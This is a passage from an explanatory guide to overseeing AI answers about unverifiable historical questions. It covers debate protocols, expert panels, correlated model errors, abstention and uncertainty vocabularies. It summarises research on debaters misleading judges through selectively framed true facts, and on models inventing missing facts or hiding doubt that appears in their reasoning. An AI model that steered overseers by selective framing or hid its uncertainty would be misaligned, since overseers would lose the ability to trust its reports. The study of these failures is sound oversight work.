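accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of the system's answers ruled out

On questions from US medical licensing exams, Yin and colleagues used 300 ruled-out answers to estimate a model's accuracy at 92.7%, which matched the result from the full answer key. On a harder general test, however, the estimates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points. In the example with four causes and 70% accuracy, it would take nearly four ruled-out answers to give as precise an estimate as one known answer, and with ten possible causes and 50% accuracy, it would take 17.

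The researchers simulated the specialists' judgments from known answers, so the experiments tested the arithmetic but not whether real specialists rule out the right answers. In the example above, if specialists mistakenly ruled out ten of the system's correct answers, the count would rise from 20 to 30 and the estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 55%. Such mistakes are likely when a cardiologist has only a chronicle as evidence. Even a perfect estimate would give only the system's average accuracy and could not show whether it was right about Alexander.

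Ruling out possibilities is still useful for checking a single claim. Doctors sometimes reach a diagnosis by excluding the alternatives, but they can usually examine the patient and order tests. Fewer such checks are possible for a historical patient. Genetic tests on Chopin's parents might exclude cystic fibrosis, for example, but examining a text could not exclude it as firmly. Outside medicine, a costume historian may rule out a proposed sitter for a portrait who died before the style of dress appeared, and an epigrapher can reject a restoration that is too long for the gap in an inscription.

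Ruling out one explanation also makes all the others more probable, including those nobody has thought of. If the overseer in the earlier example could rule out malaria, the probability of typhoid would rise from 50% to 71%, and that of "anything else" from 20% to 29%. An AI answer that concludes it was typhoid because it was not malaria leaves out the 29% chance that it was something else.

### Debate before a judge

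In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or another model decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose weaknesses in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the wider topic. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one model argued for a single answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate clearly helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but their final judgements were still unreliable, since guessing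 would have given 50%.

The results for AI judges weaker than the debaters were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no initial belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. An overseer therefore can't assume that a weaker model will judge a debate as well as a person would, or even that reading the debate will make the model more accurate.

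*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic is free to agree or disagree. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks were programming and logic problems, but an overseer can easily copy the procedure by asking a second model for one critique of an answer about the past, then looking up every document the critique mentions.

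Checking a model's claims gives a guarantee only under strict conditions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows that repeated checks can limit the risk of accepting a false claim if each check has a known chance of exposing it. Checks of references can meet this condition. Of the 24 sources ChatGPT cited on Alexander, about two did not support what it said. Someone who checked five of the 24 at random would have had a 38% chance of finding at least one of them. The typhoid diagnosis does not meet the condition, because no passage the overseer could look up has a known chance of exposing it as false.

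A debate can mislead a judge even when every statement in it is true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that debaters can still choose which true facts to present, and how to frame and order them, while leading the judge to a correct verdict. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant each step too slightly to lose the debate, but the effects add up over many rounds. Suppose two models debate whether George III had porphyria. The winner might correctly argue that he did not, but mention only facts that suggest mania. The judge would then reach the right verdict on porphyria but also believe a second diagnosis that nobody had challenged. An overseer can reduce this risk by asking each debater which facts count against its own side, and by recording a verdict only on the question debated.

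Researchers mostly score debates on questions with known answers, as in the experiments above, because otherwise they could not tell whether the judge had improved. These debates are proxy cases, and may be unusually favourable ones. In a programming debate, a critic can win by producing an input that makes the program fail. In a debate about Alexander's death, there may be no equivalent fact for either side to find. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that their results transfer to fields without such tests, but say this needs further work.

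### Case conferences and expert panels

Hospitals have long used a human form of debate. At a case conference, a doctor reasons through a patient's history in front of colleagues, who question the reasoning and suggest alternatives. Traditionally, a pathologist then reveals what the autopsy found. A conference on a historical patient can follow the same steps, but there is usually no pathologist's answer, so the participants don't learn whether the most persuasive speaker was right.

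Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges, and their results suggest that the members should vote separately. When they combined the votes of human judges who had read the same debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the second figure to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

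In panels of three copies of one model, requiring the AI judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the researchers let the judges disagree, those in a minority still tended to give way, and they did so more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models with different assigned personas, they gave way less often when they were right (18.7%) than when they were wrong (25.8%), though in panels of three this reversal could be chance. An overseer who convenes a panel, human or AI, should collect each member's written opinion before any discussion and keep the dissenting ones on file.

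In the interdisciplinary review that Muramoto recommends for retrospective diagnosis, each reviewer judges only what they know, as in partitioned supervision. A simple vote would therefore be a mistake. If a classicist shows that the Greek word behind a diagnosis doesn't mean "paralysis", three neurologists who relied on that translation should not be able to outvote her.

### When everyone relies on the same source

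Answers can be consistent and widely agreed on but still wrong, especially when everyone has learned from the same source. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about historical and living writing systems. Each model got between 74% and 82% right. All four were wrong on the same 172 questions, when only five or six would be expected if their mistakes had been independent.

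Fukui attributes the overlap to the web text that all four models learned from. That is plausible, but some questions may also be harder for any model. Some of the reference answers are debatable, particularly those about whether a script had a religious use, but 97 shared errors remain when that topic is excluded. The models were older and mostly small, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more.

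Adding more models may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* describes an experiment with 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between models whose errors are correlated, but none of the fixed rules it tested worked best in every case. No measure of agreement can detect an error that all the models share, because unanimous wrong answers look exactly like unanimous correct ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that every model agrees on the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor."

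The claim that George III had porphyria could have passed every test in this section. Models trained on the books available in 1982 might have given it a 90% probability however the question was worded, and given 10% to all other explanations. Each model's answers would have been good predictors of the others', and specialists who trusted Macalpine and Hunter's account of the symptoms would have had little reason to rule porphyria out. Two debaters could have argued at length about the symptoms while both relied on that account. Peters and his colleagues went back to the doctors' papers and found that Macalpine and Hunter had reported the symptoms selectively.

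## Spotting overconfident answers and knowing when to decline

When the only detailed account of a king's symptoms is unreliable, the best answer to a question about his illness may be that nobody can tell. AI researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer because the available information is insufficient. Language models often name a disease anyway, partly because of how developers train and test them.

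### When guessing pays

An exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers gives students no reason to leave a question blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models work the same way, and that developers have in effect trained models to do well on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

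Deducting points for mistakes changes what pays. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *p* points and declining earns 0. If the chance that the model's answer is right is *c*, then:

expected score = *c* − *p* × (1 − *c*)

This is above zero, and so better than declining, only if:

*c* > *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, *p* is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making. The confidence needed to justify answering is 50% when *p* is 1 and 75% when *p* is 3. A museum that considers a false label three times as bad as a true label is good should set *p* at 3.

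In the earlier invented example, a system gave typhoid a 50% probability of having killed Alexander. With a penalty of 3, naming typhoid has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the system should decline to name it. It could still make a less specific claim, such as that he died of an acute feverish illness. If it gives that claim a 95% probability, making it has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.

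Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, sets the penalty *p* at 1 in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. In the late-2026 results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, although its figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table shows how the same answers would score under other penalties.

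| Penalty for a wrong answer (*p*) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Fable might have declined more often if someone had told it the penalty was 3. A model's score can also rise while it guesses more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on this test than Opus 4.8, but it gave a wrong answer to 50% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 36% for Opus 4.8.

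Nobody can award or deduct these points for an unverifiable claim, so a model has to use questions that people can mark to learn when to decline, then apply that habit to questions whose answers can't be verified.

### Questions that have no answer

Testers can mark a model on an unanswerable question if they already know that it is unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out a necessary fact. The researchers made questions with missing facts by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. They counted a response as declining if it expressed doubt or pointed out what was missing, so a model did not have to refuse outright.

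Some models were nearly perfect at declining a set of questions with famously unknown answers, but some almost never declined medical questions that left out details about the patient. This difference could affect answers about history. A model can repeat the many books that call Alexander's death a mystery, but far fewer books discuss the death of a minor bishop, so a model may diagnose him as it would an ordinary patient.

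Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on. These two often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. Telling models when to decline helped. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o and o1.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked more closely at the gap between models' reasoning and their answers. They gave five reasoning models unsolvable maths problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. Sometimes they invented the missing fact, as when one model added a $9.99 handling charge to a shopping problem. At other times they repeated the same reasoning until they reached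 the length limit.

When the researchers interrupted models that were going in circles and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly said "I don't know" in more than half of those cases. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier using a model's internal activity usually distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. The researchers then used such signals to decide when to prompt a model to consider declining, which raised the rate of correct refusals to between 61% and 78% and lowered accuracy on solvable problems by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

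An overseer usually can't read a model's internal activity, but can still use the idea of interrupting it. Before asking for a diagnosis, the overseer can ask in a separate conversation what information a doctor would need to make one, and which of that information survives.

Asking a model how confident it is may not show whether it should decline to answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small models on questions posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Using the models' confidence in their own answers to pick the faulty question out of a pair worked 49% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wagner concludes that this kind of confidence mostly shows whether an attempted answer is right, not whether the model should have attempted one. Telling a model to check the assumptions first did not solve the problem, because it then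 disputed sound ones as well.

### What current models do

In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, published a test of eight newer models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research and gave each model two versions of every question. One version listed the right answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong one. Both let the model decline. The published rates imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

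| Model | Right answer listed: right | Right answer listed: wrong | Right answer listed: declined | Right answer removed: wrong | Right answer removed: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34 | 3 | 63 | 26 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 20 | 36 | 53 | 47 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58 | 42 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

Wilcox and colleagues count declining a question as a mistake whenever the right answer was among the options. That seems too harsh, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to decline. When Astra attempted these questions, it was right about nine times in ten. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, Astra would score 25 on these questions and Sol would score −68.

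More worryingly, removing the right answer from the options raised the rate of declining by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. Even Astra, the most cautious, went from about 3 wrong answers per 100 questions to 26. Someone who gives a model a list of candidate diseases, as Zhou and colleagues did for Alexander, likewise risks getting a wrong answer if the true cause is not on the list. It is safer to ask for the cause without a list first. One weakness of the Arctic test is that language models wrote and checked the questions, and no specialist reviewed them.

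### Training a model to decline

Developers can reward a model for declining during training. In the simplest scheme, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns a reward *r* between the two. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds *r*. Setting *r* to 0.8 therefore creates the same threshold as a penalty of 4 for wrong answers when declining earns 0.

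Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that ordinary training with this reward can produce a model that declines everything. A model that almost always declines makes very few attempts, so the training process has hardly any successes to reinforce. Their method instead maximises:

(1 − *r*) × log(chance of a right answer) + *r* × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

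The first logarithm falls steeply as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so if a model has stopped attempting problems, training keeps pushing it to attempt them again. On problems from a US mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

The researchers trained this model only on maths, then tested it on AbstentionBench, which also covers history and medicine. At the most cautious setting, its average F1 score for declining was 0.677, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. At a much less cautious setting, it scored 0.472. The habit of declining evidently carried over to other subjects to some extent, but an average over so many kinds of question is weak evidence of how the model handles historical claims.

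Another experiment from the same month was less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, a selector, to decide which of a small model's answers to show. On quiz questions like those in its training, the selector showed 31% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler confidence filter had shown 20%, of which 23% were wrong. On a different set of questions, 43% of the answers the selector showed were wrong, and its overall score was below zero, so it would have done better to decline every question. When the researchers corrected some of the automatic marking by hand, the score rose almost to zero.

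An overseer can't assume that a model trained to decline in one subject will decline appropriately in another. A refusal that explains what is missing is also more useful than a bare "I don't know", because the overseer can then look for the missing evidence or confirm that it no longer exists. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a medical question that lacked necessary details. Ordinary models assumed the details and chose a diagnosis, whereas a model trained to explain its refusals pointed out what was missing.

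### How the wording changes the answer

The same model may answer carefully or carelessly depending on how someone phrases the request. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built a test called HistoricalMisinfo from 500 contested events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries in 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one based on distortions that governments or political movements had promoted. They asked five models about every event in 11 ways, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter and a museum label. Three other models judged which account each response was closer to.

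With neutral wording, between 11% and 32% of a model's responses failed to match the factual account. When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, the figures rose to between 81% and 97%. Part of this rise comes from models following the user's instructions. A model that writes a one-sided speech on request might still give the factual account to someone who asked a plain question. The result is more troubling for users who don't realise that their question contains an assumption.

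The test has other limits. No professional historians helped write the accounts, and the five models were medium-sized and are now old. The judging models agreed with most human raters on about 86% of a small sample.

When the wording was neutral, the number of faults also varied by type of text. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the most, while fact checks, structured records and textbook passages had the fewest. In one case the researchers asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, meaning the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of radioactive waste exploded. The model instead described a dam that burst on 24 August and killed hundreds of people.

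An overseer who needs a museum label could first ask for a fact check with a source for each statement, verify the sources, and then have the model write the label using only the verified statements. Ortu and colleagues did not test this procedure, but it would give the model less opportunity to invent events such as a flood.

### Too much caution

A model that declines every question never makes a mistake, but is useless and can do harm by treating a settled question as open. False balance means presenting a well-supported account and a poorly supported one as equally good. In HistoricalMisinfo, it made up about 45% of Grok-3-mini's faults. Most of the other models more often left out or softened the worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a state-organised famine "agricultural difficulties".

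An answer about the Black Death that gives plague and anthrax equal space may look cautious, but it hides the DNA evidence for plague. An overseer can check whether a model is being careful or merely vague by mixing questions with well-established answers into the same set, as when testing calibration on known cases. If the model hedges as much about the Black Death as it does about Alexander, the overseer can't use its hedging to judge how strong the evidence is.

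### Inventing on purpose

Some scholars invent details deliberately. In 2008, Saidiya Hartman proposed "critical fabulation", a way of telling the stories of enslaved people and others who were ignored or silenced in archives. The writer imagines what might have happened, within the limits of the surviving records. Leaving such people out because nobody documented them would repeat the original injustice.

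Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, argue that language models' tendency to invent could help with this work, because people need a very long time to read a large archive closely enough. They tested the idea on 156 little-known people in a collection of Black writing, much of it previously hard to obtain. For each person, they made a timeline from the documents, hid one event, and asked models to supply it. One was Tyrone Guyton, a 14-year-old whom police shot dead in California in 1973. Two models suggested that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers, which was close to what the records describe.

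The best model, a version of GPT-5, came close enough to the hidden event 59.7% of the time, and most models scored below 50%. Software decided which answers were close enough, so some that passed may have the details wrong. The models did best on people's jobs and positions, averaging 45%, and worst on their thoughts and opinions, averaging 25%, so a model's guess about someone's motive deserves even less trust than its guess about their job.

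Sui and colleagues set conditions for doing this honestly. The invented story has to stay within the surviving evidence, the model should offer several possibilities instead of one, and nobody should present the speculation as fact. A museum could meet these conditions by showing two or three imagined versions of a woman's escape from slavery beside the one newspaper notice that mentions her. The museum should also label the text as invented wherever it appears online, because a later model may otherwise retrieve it as evidence.

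### Signs of overreach

An overseer can spot some overconfident answers without knowing the right one. One sign is that an answer names a cause no one has tested for. If doctors diagnose a disease from blood or tissue, the overseer should ask whether anyone has examined the patient's. In the case of Chopin's supposed alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, no one has. Similarly, an answer may name a portrait's sitter when no inscription, inventory or letter connects her with the picture.

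Precise figures without a source are another sign of overconfidence. The date of the imaginary Soviet flood made it sound researched. The overseer should ask for the document behind every exact date, dose or death toll, and remove any figure that has none. Likewise, a model that gives a diagnosis a probability of 83% should be able to provide the prior odds and likelihood ratios it used to calculate that number.

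An answer that mentions no rival explanation is also suspicious, such as an essay that fits every detail of Socrates' life to epilepsy and never considers that the inner voice he reported might have been a hunch. The answer has to explain which evidence counts against each alternative, and how strongly, so just listing alternatives at the end isn't enough.

The most revealing sign of overconfidence may be that a model stays just as confident without the main evidence. In Muramoto's example of the painter, the wife's diary raised the probability of brain damage from 20% to 60%. An overseer could give a model the whole case, note its answer, then start a new conversation and leave out the diary. If the answer is still 60%, the diary was not the reason for the model's confidence. For a famous person, the overseer should also change the names and places, as with famous test cases. If the model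 has other good evidence, it should be able to cite it.

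## Stating the uncertainty in words and numbers

An AI answer can be sound and still mislead people if its wording is vague. If a model writes that Alexander's symptoms "are consistent with typhoid", one reader may conclude that he probably had typhoid, and another only that he could have. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors who examine torture survivors have all written standards for expressing uncertainty clearly. An overseer can require an AI report to follow parts of each standard.

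### Five grades of consistency

The United Nations' *Istanbul Protocol* is a manual for investigating torture, first issued in 1999 and revised in 2022. A doctor compares each scar, injury or symptom with the person's account of what happened, then chooses one of five grades for how well they match.

| Grade | Could the alleged torture have caused this finding? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
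| Not consistent with | No | Something else must have caused it |
| Consistent with | Yes, but the finding is not specific | Many |
| Highly consistent with | Yes | Few |
| Typical of | Yes, and it usually does | Some |
| Diagnostic of | Yes | None |

The doctor also grades the findings as a whole. The overall grade is normally the highest that any one finding received, though it can be higher if many findings support the same conclusion. A low grade for one scar doesn't lower the grades of the others, because a childhood fall could have left that scar on someone the police later tortured.

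Physicians for Human Rights' *Medical evidence* explains that many forms of torture leave few traces and that other causes can produce similar marks, so doctors can usually grade the evidence only as "consistent with" or "highly consistent with" torture.

The manual avoids phrases like "more likely than not" because it leaves that judgement to the court, which also hears other evidence. An overseer has no court to pass the question to, so they need both the grade and a separate statement of how probable the claim is.

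### Grading disease in old bones

In 2015 the archaeologists Jo Appleby, Richard Thomas and Jane Buikstra recommended a slightly modified version of the five grades for ancient skeletons. Researchers would use it to grade whether a disease, rather than alleged torture, could have caused the damage to a bone. They thought that reports on ancient disease were too vague about confidence, and that shared terms would make cases easier to compare.

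*Possible cases of leprosy from the Late Copper Age* applied the modified grades to people from a site in Hungary who died between 3780 and 3650 BC. One young man's bones were "typical" of leprosy. Two other people's bones were "highly consistent" with it, although other infections could have caused the same damage. Calling all three cases "possible leprosy" would have hidden that difference.

Work on scurvy shows how a particular kind of damage gets its rating. Scurvy comes from a severe lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to make collagen, a protein that strengthens bone and blood vessels. Without enough collagen, even chewing can make small vessels bleed onto the surface of the skull. New vessels then grow to help clear the blood, and they are thought to leave pores less than a millimetre wide. If the person gets some vitamin C again, new bone may form where the bleeding was.

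Snoddy, Buckley and colleagues (2018), in *Macroscopic features of scurvy in human skeletal remains*, rated the signs of scurvy as "diagnostic" or "suggestive". A diagnostic sign must make anatomical sense and be supported by evidence from either living patients or many skeletons. This rating is weaker than the Istanbul grade "diagnostic of", because one such sign is not enough to diagnose scurvy.

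| Sign | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine pores at the side of the skull, behind the eye socket | Diagnostic | An artery to a chewing muscle runs there, and several studies report the pores |
| New bone spread along the limb bones | Diagnostic | Doctors have seen it in living patients |
| New bone inside the lower jaw, where a muscle of the mouth attaches | Suggestive | It makes anatomical sense, but Snoddy and colleagues were the first to propose it |
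| Thin, hollowed vertebrae | Suggestive | Patients with scurvy have them, but so do people with other bone diseases |

Vitamin D deficiency and old age also thin the vertebrae, so this sign has a low likelihood ratio for scurvy against those rivals.

Snoddy and colleagues call a case "probable" if the skeleton has more than one diagnostic sign, and "possible" if it has one diagnostic sign and several suggestive ones. *Behind the wall*, a study of a young person buried in Vercelli, Italy, uses a looser rule, in which two "probable" signs or three "possible" ones are enough for a probable case of scurvy or of rickets, a bone disease caused by a lack of vitamin D.

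Brickley and Morgan (2023), in *Assessing diagnostic certainty for scurvy and rickets in human skeletal remains*, warn against treating the signs of disease as a "tick-list". They recommend a small set of terms based on the Istanbul grades, and argue that the grade should depend on the range and form of the signs rather than their number.

Signs of disease in bones are often not independent, so counting each one separately can overstate the evidence, just as counting copied sources separately can. Fine pores and fresh surface bone can be signs of scurvy in infants, but healthy infants grow so fast that their bones can have them too. Suppose that each of three porous patches is twice as common in infants with scurvy as in healthy ones. If the patches were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 8. If fast growth tends to produce all three together, the second and third add almost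 nothing, and the combined ratio stays close to 2. A single sign that healthy growth rarely produces, with a ratio of 10, would be stronger evidence than all three patches.

Snoddy and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher looking for scurvy may record normal growth as disease. Some critics would therefore accept only the signs that doctors see in living patients. Snoddy and colleagues reply that most of those signs disappear soon after treatment and occur on parts of the bone that often don't survive burial. This is a good reason to use other signs, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

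The method for rating newly proposed signs could also be circular. It would test whether a new sign tends to appear alongside signs that researchers already accept. This would show that the signs go together, but if fast growth caused the accepted ones, it could have caused the new one too.

An overseer can ask an AI system to grade each symptom or document in the same way and to list what else could have caused it. A system that describes a fever as "typical of" typhoid should be able to report how often typhoid patients have such a fever and which other diseases cause it.

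### What "consistent with" leaves open

"Consistent with" means that the evidence fits a claim. It does not indicate how probable the claim is, and neither does "highly consistent with" or "typical of", because the probability also depends on the prior odds. For example, a finding that is highly consistent with a disease may be ten times as probable in people with the disease as in people without it, but if the disease is rare enough, a person with the finding still probably doesn't have it.

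| Odds on the disease before the finding | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

The finding would have the same grade in every row. George III's symptoms could be highly consistent with porphyria, for instance, but he would still be unlikely to have had the disease because it is so rare.

The phrase "consistent with" also doesn't favour one explanation over another. A short illness with fever is consistent with typhoid, malaria and West Nile virus, so a model that mentions only typhoid misleads the reader, even though its statement is true. Seshat's category "inferred present" has a similar limit, because it describes the kind of evidence behind an answer but not how probable the answer is.

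### Scales that state a probability

Two other standards attach percentages to words. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that applies to all US intelligence agencies. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the uncertainty terms for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

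| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

A claim with a 60% probability is "likely" on the first scale but "about as likely as not" on the second. An AI report that uses these words should therefore name the scale or print the percentages beside them.

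Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but if a model gives a 50% chance that a bishop had malaria when no record describes his illness, the number looks like an estimate and only reflects a lack of knowledge.

Both standards also separate likelihood from confidence, which concerns how good the basis for a judgement is. Suppose complete parish registers show that smallpox caused one in five deaths in a town. They would give a solid basis for estimating a 20% chance that smallpox killed an unnamed person buried there. The same 20% estimate that typhoid killed Alexander would have a much weaker basis.

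In the IPCC's system, confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Evidence is usually strongest when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. An overseer should apply "independent" strictly, because AI models, like copied books, can agree because they draw on the same source.

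ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior officials' questions showed they were confused by assessments that did this. In a report on Alexander's death, readers could easily take "We have low confidence that typhoid is unlikely" as an argument for typhoid. Two sentences are clearer: "Typhoid is unlikely to have killed Alexander. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because the fullest account dates from about four centuries after his death."

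The two standards differ over when to give no estimate. If something is ambiguous or impossible to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe only the evidence and the agreement, without assigning a confidence level. They reserve probabilities for findings held with high or very high confidence. Under that rule, most unverifiable claims would get no number. ODNI says that analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

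ODNI's approach suits an overseer better, because the museum has to print something. But the overseer still needs a way to decide when not to give a probability. *Medical Evidence of Human Rights Violations against Non-Arabic-Speaking Civilians in Darfur* offers a practical one. Two reviewers, who couldn't see each other's assessments, decided whether each medical record had enough detail to support an opinion before grading it. If reviewers of a historical claim decide that the records are too thin, the overseer can leave the probability blank and explain why.

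Well-established claims don't need a statement of uncertainty. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. For example, a textbook can say without qualification that plague caused the Black Death.

### How people use and read these words

People may not use a careful scale as its designers intended. Bianchi, Focardi and colleagues (2021), in *Tortures alleged by migrants in Italy*, reviewed 196 reports on asylum seekers from a service in Florence set up to follow the Istanbul Protocol. The same four doctors, working in pairs, wrote all the reports and replaced the Protocol's five grades with three. They used "compatible" in 114 reports (58%), "incompatible" in five (3%) and "inconclusive" in 77 (39%).

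"Compatible" covered both ordinary scars, which many accidents can cause, and the distinctive marks of a flail. "Inconclusive" also had more than one meaning. In 65 of the inconclusive reports, the doctors described individual injuries but gave no overall opinion, and in 12 they linked only some of the injuries to torture. X-rays were available in just 3% of cases, and the doctors never asked for more. With further checks, they might have been able to judge some of the inconclusive cases.

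Bianchi and colleagues call for better training, which would probably help. A form with separate questions might also help, because people could then no longer use one word for both "we didn't look" and "nothing could show this".

Climate scientists have had similar trouble. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, the IPCC had not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, although critics said authors applied it inconsistently and the differences between its scales were unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises an IPCC summary for using the likelihood words without their percentages. It also says that adding "high confidence" to a general statement can mean little more than "we think that".

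Readers agree about some words more than others. In a CIA survey, analysts most often took "probably" to mean 75%, and policy staff most often took it to mean 70%. For "undoubtedly", the figures were 100% and 90%. The differences are small, but the respondents met such words in their work, and museum visitors may agree less about what they mean.

In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes a quiz that asked people which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. Nobody rated "almost no chance" above "will happen", but people split almost evenly over "could happen" and "might happen". Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. AI answers about the past often use words like these, and changing "could" to "might" will not make a claim noticeably more cautious.

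### Do numbers claim too much?

Some people object that a percentage gives a false impression of precision. Nobody can check the calibration of estimates about Alexander, so printing "15%" may make a guess look like a measurement, especially if a computer produced the number.

The usual argument for giving numbers is that vague words hide disagreement. Two reviewers can both write that typhoid "may" have killed Alexander when one means a 5% chance and the other means 40%. If they write the numbers down, they can see that they disagree and work out whether they differ over the prior odds or a particular piece of evidence. Readers can still imagine a number when none is given.

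This reply is convincing for an overseer's working notes, but less so for a museum label, where nobody can ask how the estimate was made. A range is usually better than a single figure in both. Whether the imprecision matters depends on the decision. If a museum names a cause only when its probability is above 75%, as in the earlier example, it leaves the cause out whether the estimate is 5% or 40%. Estimates of 70% and 85% lead to different decisions, so the reviewers would have to look more closely at the evidence.

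Intelligence analysts have long argued over whether to state uncertainty in words or numbers. According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with putting percentages in two of its main series of reports. As a compromise, the current directive assigns each probability phrase a numerical range.

### A short report form

No single standard covers everything an overseer needs. The following form, which is not an established standard, combines the three with the earlier distinctions between levels of claim and between testable and unverifiable claims.

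1. **The claim and its level.** State one claim, and say whether it concerns what someone recorded, the pattern in the records (as in a syndromic diagnosis), or the cause.
2. **The evidence and its independence.** Give the earliest source for each item, merge the copies, and assign an Istanbul grade to each finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for a similar "traceable account" of how authors reached a judgement.
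3. **The rivals considered.** ODNI requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives. The list should include "something else".
4. **The probability or range.** Give the chance that the claim is false as well, since Mastrandrea and colleagues note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. State the confidence in a separate sentence.
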